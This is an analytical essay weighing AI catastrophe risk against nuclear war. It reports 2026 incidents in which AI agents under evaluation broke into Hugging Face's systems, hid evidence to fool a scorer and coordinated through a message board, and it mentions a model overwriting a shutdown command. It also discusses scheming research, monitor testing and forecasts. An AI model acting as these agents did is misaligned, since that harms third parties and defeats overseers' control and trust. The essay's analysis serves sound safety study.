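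Others see badly contained software pursuing an assigned task. OpenAI said its models had acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", and Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", as Fortune reports. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" because it anthropomorphizes software and obscures other issues.

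Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, is suspicious of how the largest companies use such warnings. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published on 13 September 2026, he says they are using fear to ask for looser competition rules and control over everyone else's standards. He also says that he does not downplay the risks, and that cyberattack is getting cheaper faster than defence is getting better. He may be right about the companies, but that would not explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face.

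The two readings overlap more than their supporters suggest, because an AI system can do what it was trained to do and still be out of control. AISI comes close to saying this about its own incident, concluding that the agent acted to complete its task and that deception emerged as a by-product.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the July behavior came from an assigned task and weak containment, we would expect agents to follow the rules once the task is solvable, the rules are explicit and the network is closed. We would also expect them to do little that doesn't help their score, and not to try to keep running after the task ends. If July showed the beginnings of loss of control, we would expect some agents to keep breaking rules under those better conditions, in ordinary work as well as in tests. We would also expect some to try to keep running, or keep their access,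 even when no score depends on it.

So far the evidence mostly fits the view that the agents were trying to complete their assigned tasks. Their hiding of evidence fits too, because they were trying to fool the scorer. METR also found that some agents joined experiments that risked failing their own task in order to get information for the group. This fits less well, because it is odd behaviour for software that only pursues its own score. But agents that took such risks sometimes believed they would be disqualified anyway, so they may have had little to lose.

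The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that better-designed tests would solve the problem. Some of AISI's tasks wrongly appeared to require going out of bounds, which probably encouraged the agents to do so. But in other runs, an agent went out of bounds even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

AISI could test the effect of explicit rules in a fairly small experiment by repeating the runs with solvable tasks, a plain rule against contacting outsiders and a convincing replica of the internet. If Mythos 5 still misbehaved in 21% of runs, the chance of 13 runs in a row without misbehaviour would be about 0.79^13, or just under 5%. A few dozen clean runs would be good evidence that the rule had worked, as long as each agent started afresh and didn't recognise the replica as a test.

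Training may have caused the Hugging Face attack. Hindustan Times traces it, and another like it, to a method that rewards a model whenever a program confirms its final answer, however the model got there, so a successful cheat gets the same reward as honest work. This is plausible, but The Decoder reports that METR still wants independent researchers to investigate whether particular training runs reinforced such misbehaviour, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

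### The chimpanzee comparison

A year before AISI's own incident, its researchers published a sharp criticism of experiments on AI scheming, in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues goals that people didn't intend. Summerfield and colleagues compare these experiments with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's celebrated 16-sign "sentence" was repeated begging for an orange.

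Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming has similar faults. They say it relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, doesn't clearly define scheming, and describes results in words that imply the model has a mind. One often-repeated anecdote is that GPT-4 lied to a worker on the website TaskRabbit to get past a test meant to keep out bots. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and done the browsing for the model.

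Summerfield and colleagues also argue that some findings are alarming mainly because of the story around them. In a well-known experiment, a model blackmailed a fictional employee, but the researchers had written the scenario to close off other ways of reaching the goal. Suppose a model is instructed to recommend one dessert, has information that another is better, and wavers between them. Summerfield and colleagues say this would be formally equivalent to many published findings on scheming, but nobody would see it as a threat to humanity.

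They answer several likely objections. One is that an anecdote is enough when the worst case is so bad. They reply that a single episode can't show whether there is a stable tendency, just as one wrong line call doesn't show that a tennis player cheats. Another is that evidence of scheming should face a lower bar because the consequences could be catastrophic. They reply that the importance of an outcome shouldn't change how people assess the evidence for it, which seems right. They concede that AI is improving quickly while chimpanzees were not, and that researchers may sometimes need to publish before running every control.

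Only some of their criticisms apply to the incidents of July 2026. Hugging Face was a real company and the maintainer a real person, so the alarm doesn't come from a fictional scenario. METR and AISI also counted what happened instead of relying on a few striking transcripts. But neither incident had a control condition, since nobody had planned it as an experiment. The criticism of mental language also still applies. When METR quotes an agent's chain of thought as "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", we can't tell whether anything like excitement lay behind the words. That uncertainty doesn't affect the count of messages sent, but it may affect claims about what the agents believed or wanted.

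### What was missing in 2023

The evidence was much thinner three years ago. Hadshar (2023) reviewed the literature and interviewed six researchers, none of them sceptics, for *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*. She found strong evidence of *specification gaming*, in which a system meets its goal as literally stated but not as intended. In one example, a program rewarded for hitting targets in a boat-racing game drove in circles, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race. The attack on Hugging Face looks like the same fault in a far more capable system.

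For most of the other steps towards loss of control, Hadshar found little evidence from actual systems.

| What the evidence lacked in 2023 | Position after the incidents of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Systems that pursue a goal persistently | Largely observed: agents worked together for days to beat a scorer |
| Systems that can tell a test from real use | Partly observed: models often can, but AISI doesn't know when its agent realised that its actions were real |
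| Harmful cases of a system learning the wrong goal in training | Still uncertain: investigators can see behaviour, but not which goal (if any) produced it |
| Systems seeking power in the real world | Partly observed: agents took control of outside systems, but there is little sign that they wanted it beyond the task |
| Catastrophic harm from a badly specified goal | Not observed |

The entry on power depends on how power-seeking is defined. Hadshar uses the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's definition, which requires active efforts to gain *and maintain* power in ways the designers didn't intend. The agents gained some power. We don't know whether they would have tried to keep it once they had their passing scores, and the answer differs between the two readings of the incidents.

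Hadshar concluded that it was hard to be very confident either that AI systems seeking power posed a large existential risk or that they posed none. The new evidence makes it harder to be confident that there is no risk, but it does much less to support confidence that the risk is large, because evidence of catastrophic harm is still missing.

### Could anyone have failed to stop them?

To kill thousands of people by itself, an AI system would have to survive attempts to stop it or go unnoticed for long enough, and it would need control over something that can kill. The agents of July 2026 had administrator rights at a software company and some fake accounts.

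People stopped the agents quickly once they noticed them. AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. But its agents had begun their unsanctioned activity three days earlier, and OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems for about two days. Detection was the weak point in both cases, and a system doesn't have to overcome human opposition while it goes undetected.

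Neither incident really tested whether an AI system could resist being shut down. An operator can easily end a run on computers it controls, but stopping a copy of the model on somebody else's computers would be harder. The shutdown experiment with the maths problems doesn't settle this either, because overwriting a command doesn't show that a model could keep running when people can cut the power.

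According to Geo News' *Doomsday tech* (2026), Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and prominent voice on AI safety, told the news agency AFP that fears of AI killing everyone are not about current systems. He said human misuse is probably the greater risk over the next year or two. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that the situation is "still controllable". Both are expert judgements, not measurements, but Russell's is notable because he takes the danger from future systems very seriously.

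A more direct test would measure what models can do, rather than what they are inclined to do. Researchers could instruct a frontier model to stay running on a sealed network, give it a head start, and have skilled defenders try to remove it. If the strongest models quickly lost even when told to resist, that would be good evidence that present systems can't defeat determined people, unless the models were underperforming on purpose. There would be strong evidence that they can if a model kept returning for weeks after the defenders knew about it, or if, outside a test, a company ended an agent's run and later found a copy still working on computers the company didn't control.

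Evidence that AI agents could survive on their own would still not show that they would kill people. The former OpenAI worker in DT Next asks whether the agents would have taken down a hospital's computers to reach their goal. Nobody knows, but researchers could test this with a realistic replica of a hospital network in which an agent could pass only by disabling equipment that patients need. If agents regularly disabled the equipment while treating the patients as real, the claim that AI could cause mass harm on its own would look much stronger. Consistent refusals across many models and tasks would weaken it.

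Companies could also test their monitoring by having staff secretly plant rule-breaking agents among the ordinary ones and count how many the monitors catch. Catching 59 out of 59 would show, with 95% confidence, that the monitors miss fewer than one in 20 agents of the kind planted. Showing that they miss fewer than one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 catches in a row.

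## How do arguments get from today's AI to a catastrophe, and where can they fail?

Researchers can run tests like these only on AI systems that exist, but Soares's prediction is about systems that nobody has built. To reason from existing systems to future ones, some people extend a measured trend, some multiply the probabilities of a series of steps, and others work through a scenario and ask what an AI would need to carry it out. The famine estimates for nuclear war are projections too, and most of their uncertainty also comes from a few poorly understood causal links.

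### A trend in the length of tasks

The best-known trend in AI comes from METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR introduced the *time horizon* in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR gives people and AI agents the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It times the people, then fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures:

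chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. If *k* is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon completes four-hour tasks 80% of the time.

As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, not the agent's chance on each one. On tasks near its own horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

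In January 2026, METR (2026) calculated that the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. These figures depend on the choice of tasks. METR's older set gave 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. Switching to the new set also lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

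Extending the trend magnifies such differences. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. A month of full-time work is roughly 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings more. Reaching that would take 11 months at the fastest of METR's rates and two years at the slowest. But David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy", and the confidence interval for this model ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). With that uncertainty included, month-long tasks could come anywhere from four months to almost three years after the model's release.

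The estimates are noisiest at the top of the scale. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. In January its test set had 228 tasks, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, the curve fitted to its results crosses 50% somewhere beyond the data, and a few lucky runs or faulty tasks can move that point a long way. METR therefore marks any estimate above 16 hours on this set as unreliable.

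In November METR published results from longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) says that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were weaker where the work required judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

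Equal increases in time horizon also may not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, thinks every measure of AI ability has this weakness, because none has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Even if the time horizon on METR's chart doubles steadily, progress in whatever matters for safety could be slowing down or speeding up.

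Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart is almost no help in judging whether AI will replace workers or threaten lives. He objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. METR accepts much of the first objection and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. But Witkin's conclusion seems too strong. On the same kind of test, models went from completing tasks that take people a few minutes to completing tasks that take several hours in under three years, and no plausible bias in the timing of people would produce a gain that large.

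Even a perfectly measured trend in the length of tasks AI can complete would not show how many people AI is likely to kill. Any competent software engineer can complete projects that take months, and hardly any of them could kill a thousand people. The ability to complete longer tasks matters because many plans for causing mass harm would take a long time, and because one model can run as thousands of copies. Anyone who argues from this trend to a catastrophe still has to explain why an AI or its user would attempt such a plan, how they would carry out the physical steps, and why nobody would stop them.

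### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If AI systems do more of the research that produces better AI, each model could arrive sooner than the last, and a projection from past years would underestimate the pace of progress. This is called recursive self-improvement. Suppose the next generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each one after it takes 20% less time than the one before. Any number of generations would then take less than 60 months in total (12 ÷ 0.2). That pattern could not last long in practice, but a few generations of it would leave much less time for safety work. If the research also got 25% harder with each generation, the two effects would cancel out, and every generation would take 12 months.

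The best evidence on which of these is nearer the truth comes from inside one company. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main measurement. Scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that about 80% of the speed-up comes from AI, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

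Anthropic employees who used the company's strongest internal model told METR that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Progress has only doubled, so either they badly overestimate the gain or most of it is lost between finishing a task and producing a better model, and both may well be true.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement.

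Anthropic also had reason to exaggerate its speed, because it was about to sell shares to the public, and reason to play it down, because its safety policy calls for stronger protections once AI has doubled the pace of its research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration.

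Part of the increase may be Anthropic catching up with its rivals. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speedup falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, but spending on staff, data and experiments could still have contributed.

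In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reports the economists' finding and objects more broadly to projections from benchmark scores. He prefers figures that OpenAI and Google have published on the work their own staff give to AI. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The task length projected from benchmark scores is about 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure. Naam adds that the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts.

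The size of the gap matters less than whether it is growing. A 33-fold shortfall is about five doublings, or 15 months at METR's fastest rate, so performance on real work would stay about 15 months behind benchmark scores if it improved equally fast. If it improves much more slowly, projections from the benchmarks will become less accurate every month. Four months of data from one company can't show which is happening. Naam also adjusted OpenAI's figures to allow for impossible tasks and faulty tools, and staff may give stronger models vaguer and harder jobs of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement.

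METR found rapid progress, but in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) it agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, though it thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The blogger Zvi discusses the same investigation in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He thinks full self-improvement may be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation, and that if it comes that fast everyone will probably die. Some data support the extrapolation, but the prediction that everyone will die also depends on premises about the resulting systems' goals and abilities, which METR's data don't address.

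### Carlsmith's six steps

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out these further premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. He was writing about AI that makes and carries out plans, understands what it could gain from having power over people, and outperforms the best humans at some tasks that give power, such as scientific research or military strategy.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate | Steps 1–5 lower by 10 points | Steps 1–5 higher by 10 points |
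|---|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, such AI is possible and affordable to build | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| 3. Versions that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that do but still look attractive | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do great damage (say, over $1 trillion) | 65% | 55% | 75% |
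| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six steps** | **5.1%** | **1.8%** | **12.0%** |

The total is the product 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. Few people could defend the difference between a 40% and a 50% chance of step 3, but raising each of the first five probabilities by 10 percentage points gives a total more than six times as high as lowering each by 10 points. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Small revisions can produce a change of that size, because raising each of the first five numbers by 15% of its value (from 40% to 46%, for example) doubles the total.

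Steps 1 and 2 look more likely now than they did in 2021, since companies are spending heavily to build agents that plan and act. Setting both at 95% and leaving the other steps unchanged gives an overall probability of 8.9%. Step 3 is less clear. The incidents of summer 2026 involved systems that were attractive to use and still acted outside their bounds, but they don't show that well-behaved versions are *much* harder to build. Their damage was also far below the trillion dollars in step 4. Nobody has observed anything like step 5, so its 40% is almost entirely a judgement.

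In step 6, Carlsmith asked whether humanity would lose its long-term potential, not how many people would die. That loss could happen with billions of people still alive, so his 5% can't be compared directly with the chance of a nuclear war that kills a billion people. Someone who thought humanity would survive its loss of power in half of the cases that make up the 5% would put the chance of extinction by this route at only about 2.6%.

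Carlsmith's reviewers tried the exercise too, and their results ranged from less than one in a million to Soares's figure of more than 77%. The six steps helped the reviewers see where they disagreed but did little to reduce the disagreement.

Some critics think that multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps makes a danger look too small. Every added step lowers the product, and people are reluctant to write 99% even when they should. Six steps at 90% each come to 53%, but at 99% each they come to 94%. It is also hard to estimate a later step as if the earlier ones had already happened. Whoever estimates step 5 has to imagine a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. In that world AI would evidently be hard to control, though governments would also have had a very clear warning.

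A single chain leaves out other routes as well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list five ways in which AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- AI systems with the wrong goals take over.
- A person or group uses obedient AI to dominate the world.
- A country goes to war to stop a rival from getting there first.
- A series of smaller disruptions ends in social collapse.
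- People gradually hand over control because competition rewards it.

If each of the five routes had a 2% chance of leading to catastrophe and they were independent, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that these routes rest on substantively different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. That seems only partly right. Most of the routes need AI far more capable than today's, so anyone who doubts that such AI is coming should lower several of the five probabilities together. War is the clearest exception, since governments would only have to *believe* that a rival was about to get such AI.

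The same method can also make a danger look too big. An author may leave out a necessary step, and including a step with a 50% chance would halve the estimate. Each step can sound plausible because it is part of a coherent story. Readers who would have said "one in a thousand" if asked directly may accept six steps at 40% each, which multiply to about four in a thousand. Someone who distrusts the total can at least look for a missing step or route, which is harder with a single number like Hubinger's 10%.

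### What an AI would need to kill everyone

In 2025, three researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, worked backward from human extinction to ask how an AI could cause it through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate). Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and they tested it by trying to find such a scenario.

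The RAND team thought that nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone, even if an AI could set off every warhead in the world, because people are too numerous and too widely spread. A pathogen seemed more plausible, but still very difficult. A disease that killed 99.99% of 8.3 billion people would leave 830,000 alive, many of them in isolated places where the AI would have to find them. The team also considered geoengineering with industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. Enough of these gases could make the planet uninhabitable, but someone would have to manufacture them on a huge scale without being stopped.

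In all these cases the AI would need four things. It would have to adopt human extinction as an objective. It would need control over physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants. It would have to persuade people to help, or hide what it was doing for long enough. And it would have to keep itself running without people, because power stations would lose their staff long before the last survivors died. The RAND team thought an AI lacking any one of these would fail, but did not rule out that people might build one with all four.

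Soares would reject the first requirement, because he expects the deaths to be a by-product of other goals. He would probably also expect a cleverer AI to find a fourth method. But the remaining requirements are useful even to people who agree with him, because evaluators can measure how well a model persuades people, whether it can keep an operation hidden, and how long its computers would run unattended.

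The study also barely covers catastrophes short of extinction. An attacker who wanted to kill a billion people wouldn't need to find the survivors or operate without human help afterwards. Gates's warning could therefore be right even if the RAND team's doubts about extinction are justified.

### AI as a cause of nuclear war

AI might also cause mass deaths by making people more likely to use the weapons they already have. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke looked for ways military AI could kill at least a million people across several regions. They considered swarms of autonomous drones unlikely to do so in the near term, partly because industry made too few. That reason is weaker now that Ukraine alone makes millions of drones a year, though people steer most of them. They thought using AI in, around or against nuclear forces had a much higher potential for catastrophe, and described six ways it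 could make escalation more likely.

AI Frontiers' guest commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) rejects the scenario, usual in films, in which AI launches the missiles itself. It also dismisses a widely reported experiment in which language models playing out crises turned to nuclear weapons 95% of the time. It argues that no political leader would hand over the most important decision of their life. American law calls for a human in the loop, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch.

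In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are less sure that every nuclear power would keep to this. The Soviet Union built the "dead hand" system to automate part of the decision to retaliate, and a weaker state that feared losing its weapons in a surprise attack might want something similar.

The commentary itself warns about human behavior, starting with the arms race. Leaders seem to believe that second place in AI is worth nothing, whereas a country with far fewer warheads than its rival can still deter an attack. Leaders may also misjudge one another, because they can't count a rival's AI capabilities as they can, at least roughly, count its warheads and submarines. Americans misjudged even the Soviet Union's bombers and missiles in the 1950s, when they feared a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" that did not exist.

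Rendall and colleagues add a danger specific to nuclear forces. If a government suspected that AI would soon let its rival find its submarines or shoot down its missiles, it might be quicker to launch in a crisis. They note that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such a system, but a government that merely feared the system would work might still be quicker to launch.

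Last, the commentary argues that leaders used to have 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning of attack, and that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, which use AI for guidance, cut this to less than ten. The danger is real, but the commentary overstates AI's part in it. Missiles from a submarine near the coast could already arrive in about ten minutes during the Cold War, and the software that guides hypersonic weapons has little in common with a frontier model.

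None of the three sources has measured how much these mechanisms raise the probability of war. AI might even lower it. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI could help monitor arms control agreements and might be less prone than people to emotion and misperception in a crisis.

If AI raises the risk of nuclear war, any ranking of the two dangers has a double-counting problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of nuclear war over the next decade is 5% and would be 4% without AI. Abolishing nuclear weapons would remove all 5 percentage points, and abolishing AI would remove 1. Both figures are correct, but they add up to 6 points when the total risk is only 5. One point is counted twice because it depends on both technologies, so abolishing either would remove it.

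If such a war killed 100 million people, the expected toll would be 5 million. Someone who counts deaths by weapon would attribute all 5 million to nuclear weapons, while someone who counts the deaths expected only because of AI would also attribute 1 million of them to AI. Either method is fair if the person states which one they used and counts the shared million only once in the total. People often publish estimates without stating their method. A figure for "catastrophe caused by AI" may include wars that AI provoked, and a figure for nuclear war may already allow for AI's influence.

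### When the argument itself may be wrong

Projections usually come with a probability, but that probability assumes that the argument behind it is right. In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a way to allow for the possibility that it isn't. If X is the disaster and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The overall probability of disaster is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound times the chance that it is sound, plus the probability of disaster if the argument is unsound times the chance that it is unsound.

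"Probing the Improbable" is mainly about reassuring arguments, such as the physicists' case that the Large Hadron Collider would not destroy the Earth. Suppose a safety argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument contains a serious mistake. Suppose also that the chance of disaster would be 1% if it did. The overall probability is then about one in 100,000, almost all of it from the possibility of a mistake. That is 10,000 times the figure in the argument.

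The formula also applies to alarming arguments. Suppose someone gives the case for an AI catastrophe only a 10% chance of being sound. They put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if the case is sound and 0.1% if it isn't. Although they are 90% sure that the argument fails, they should still put the overall chance of catastrophe at 0.50 × 0.10 + 0.001 × 0.90 = 0.0509, or about 5.1%.

Nearly all of that 5.1% comes from multiplying the 50% by the 10%. If the chance of catastrophe without the argument were ten times as high, at 1%, the total would only rise to 5.9%. But if the person gave the argument a 1% chance of being sound instead of 10%, the total would fall to 0.6%, and at 20% it would rise to 10.1%. The person has to supply these numbers, and no set of similar arguments has a known success rate to use as a guide, so the 10% mostly reflects how convincing the person finds this one.

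Evidence can still change this estimate. A finding three times as likely if the argument is sound as if it isn't would raise the 10% probability that the argument is sound to 25%, and the overall probability to about 12.6%. A finding three times as likely if the argument fails would lower the 10% to 3.6%, and the overall probability to about 1.9%.

Estimates of nuclear risk must also allow for the chance that a finding is wrong. Suppose someone is 80% confident in the Los Alamos finding that a small war between India and Pakistan would not cause a nuclear winter. They put the chance of severe cooling after such a war at 1% if the finding is right and 50% if it is wrong. The overall chance is then 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.20, or 10.8%, and more than 90% of that comes from the possibility that the finding is wrong. A survey of how much flammable material Indian and Pakistani cities contain would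 therefore probably change the estimate more than another simulation with the same assumptions about fuel.

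## Can experts and forecasters say which danger is greater?

Carlsmith's reviewers all read the same argument, but their estimates ranged from less than one in a million to more than 77%. A larger group that included people with good forecasting records might do better. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose researchers include the superforecasting pioneer Philip Tetlock, tried this from June to October 2022 in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

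The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons. They worked in teams, saw one another's forecasts, wrote down their reasons and could then revise their own forecasts. FRI offered money for accurate forecasts and for persuading others. It counted an event as a catastrophe if more than a tenth of humanity died within five years, and as extinction if fewer than 5,000 people were left. The medians below come from FRI's summary of the nuclear forecasts and from the summary on AI that it wrote with Rose Hadshar.

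| Outcome and group | Danger | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | Nuclear | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| | AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, experts | Nuclear | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
| | AI | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | Nuclear | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| | AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, experts | Nuclear | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |
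| | AI | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

### The ranking changes with the threshold and the date

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction by then. These forecasts, made by the same 88 people, are consistent. Dividing the extinction median by the catastrophe median implies that they gave a nuclear catastrophe roughly a 2% chance of causing extinction, and an AI catastrophe roughly 18%.

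The forecasters' written reasons fit this. They pointed out that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that nobody would aim warheads at the Arctic tundra or a remote Pacific island. Some of the ways they imagined AI causing harm would reach people everywhere, such as machines using up the resources humans need or cooling the planet until it is uninhabitable. Others doubted that an AI would devote the resources needed to hunt down remote communities.

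An earlier poll shows the same pattern. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked experts how likely various disasters were before 2100. The experts put the chance of killing at least a billion people at 10% for nuclear wars and 5% for superintelligent AI, but the chance of causing human extinction at 1% for nuclear wars and 5% for AI. Those figures imply that any AI disaster that killed a billion people would kill everyone, which is hard to believe, so the poll is at best weak support.

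The ranking also depends on the date. Both groups in the tournament thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely than an AI catastrophe by 2030, and the superforecasters thought it was 50 times as likely. Superforecasters also thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause extinction by 2030, though they put the chance of nuclear extinction at only one in 100,000. For the period up to 2050, the experts thought an AI catastrophe was more likely than a nuclear one.

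Different experts estimated each danger, 13 for nuclear weapons and about 30 for AI, so their figures aren't a ranking in the same sense. If AI experts are more pessimistic people, or if the more worried ones were more willing to take part, AI would get higher estimates for that reason alone. FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that participants who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others. A general tendency to expect the worst may therefore explain part of the gap between the groups.

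We can roughly estimate expected harm from these medians, though none measures it directly. Suppose that every catastrophe short of extinction kills a tenth of 8.3 billion people, the smallest share that could count. The superforecasters' numbers then imply about 39 million expected deaths from nuclear weapons by 2100 and 46 million from AI. AI's figure is higher because its small chance of extinction adds so many deaths. If non-extinction catastrophes kill 30% of humanity instead, the figures become 104 million for nuclear weapons and 75 million for AI. The two are equal if the share is about 14%. These estimates ignore disasters that kill less than a tenth of humanity, such as a nuclear war that killed 200 million people. Including them might well point to nuclear weapons as the greater danger.

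The AI figures are also old. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the most careful comparison of the two dangers predates nearly all the developments that have since made people worry about AI.

### How accurate the forecasters have been

By 2025, FRI could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against what had happened. Its report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, shows that experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI, and that superforecasters underestimated it more.

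| What AI achieved | Chance superforecasters had given it | Chance experts had given it |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition-style maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
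| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

These results favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters', but it is unclear by how much. If the four results were independent surprises, we could multiply their ratios, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If they were all one surprise, it would favour the experts by only about 2.5 to 1. The second figure is probably closer to the truth, because general improvements in language models contributed to all four results.

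The experts may also have done better here because they expected rapid change in general. Both groups overestimated how fast green technology would advance, and the experts overestimated it more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple program that extended current trends, or one that predicted no change, although taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

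FRI had hoped that accuracy on short-range questions would show whose long-range estimates deserved more trust, but that accuracy had almost no correlation with participants' views on nuclear, AI or other long-term risks. Superforecasters are trusted mainly for their record, which so far gives no reason to prefer their low estimate of AI risk to the experts' higher one.

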